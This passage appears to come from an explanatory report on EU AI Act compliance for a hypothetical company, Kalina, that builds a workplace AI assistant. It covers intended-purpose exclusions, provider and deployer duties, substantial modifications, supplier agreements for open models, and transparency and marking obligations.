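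Under the draft guidance, high-risk uses would also be part of the assistant's intended purpose if Kalina presents it as suitable for any task and does not rule those uses out. Sales materials count as well as instructions, so Kalina can't exclude recruitment in its terms and then use a sales demonstration to show customers how to rank applicants.

A clear exclusion also reduces Kalina's duties if a customer turns the assistant into a recruitment tool anyway. The customer then becomes the provider, and Kalina would normally have to give it technical documentation, warn it of known faults and provide access for testing. Kalina is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that nobody was to change the assistant into a high-risk system. When Kalina licenses a finished system from someone else, the supplier may have the same exemption, so Kalina should read the supplier's exclusions before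 it promises a customer anything.

Once Kalina has a high-risk product, even small changes need attention. Schnurr considers a recruitment system whose owner retrains it on the past year's applications, lowers the score needed for the shortlist, or receives a new underlying model from the vendor. Each of these changes could use far less than a third of the original compute and still affect who gets an interview. Whether a change is substantial depends partly on what the first conformity assessment anticipated. Kalina could define that assessment broadly and do more work at the start, or define it narrowly and risk having to repeat it.

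Kalina's customers would have duties too. Under Article 26, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, an employer must assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system and tell affected workers before using it. If the employer controls the system's logs, it must also keep them for at least six months. Customers will probably expect Kalina to build the tools for these tasks, so Kalina should include them in the price.

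Using an open model also raises a contract problem. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies the model, covering the information and technical help the provider needs. The Act exempts free and open-source components from this requirement, but not general-purpose models. Kalina would therefore seem to need an agreement with Alibaba, which may never have heard of Kalina. A standard download licence is a kind of written agreement, but it is unlikely to commit Alibaba to providing the help the article describes. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for such contracts, but these would not oblige Alibaba to sign one.

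Even if Kalina stays with the simple payroll assistant, it must tell employees that they are talking to a machine unless that is obvious. The Act also requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the text in a form that software can detect, with some exceptions. Mayer Brown's July update gives 2 December 2026 as the starting date for that duty. If the assistant acts as an agent, for example by writing to a tax adviser, it should also disclose whom it is acting for, according to the Commission's transparency guidelines.
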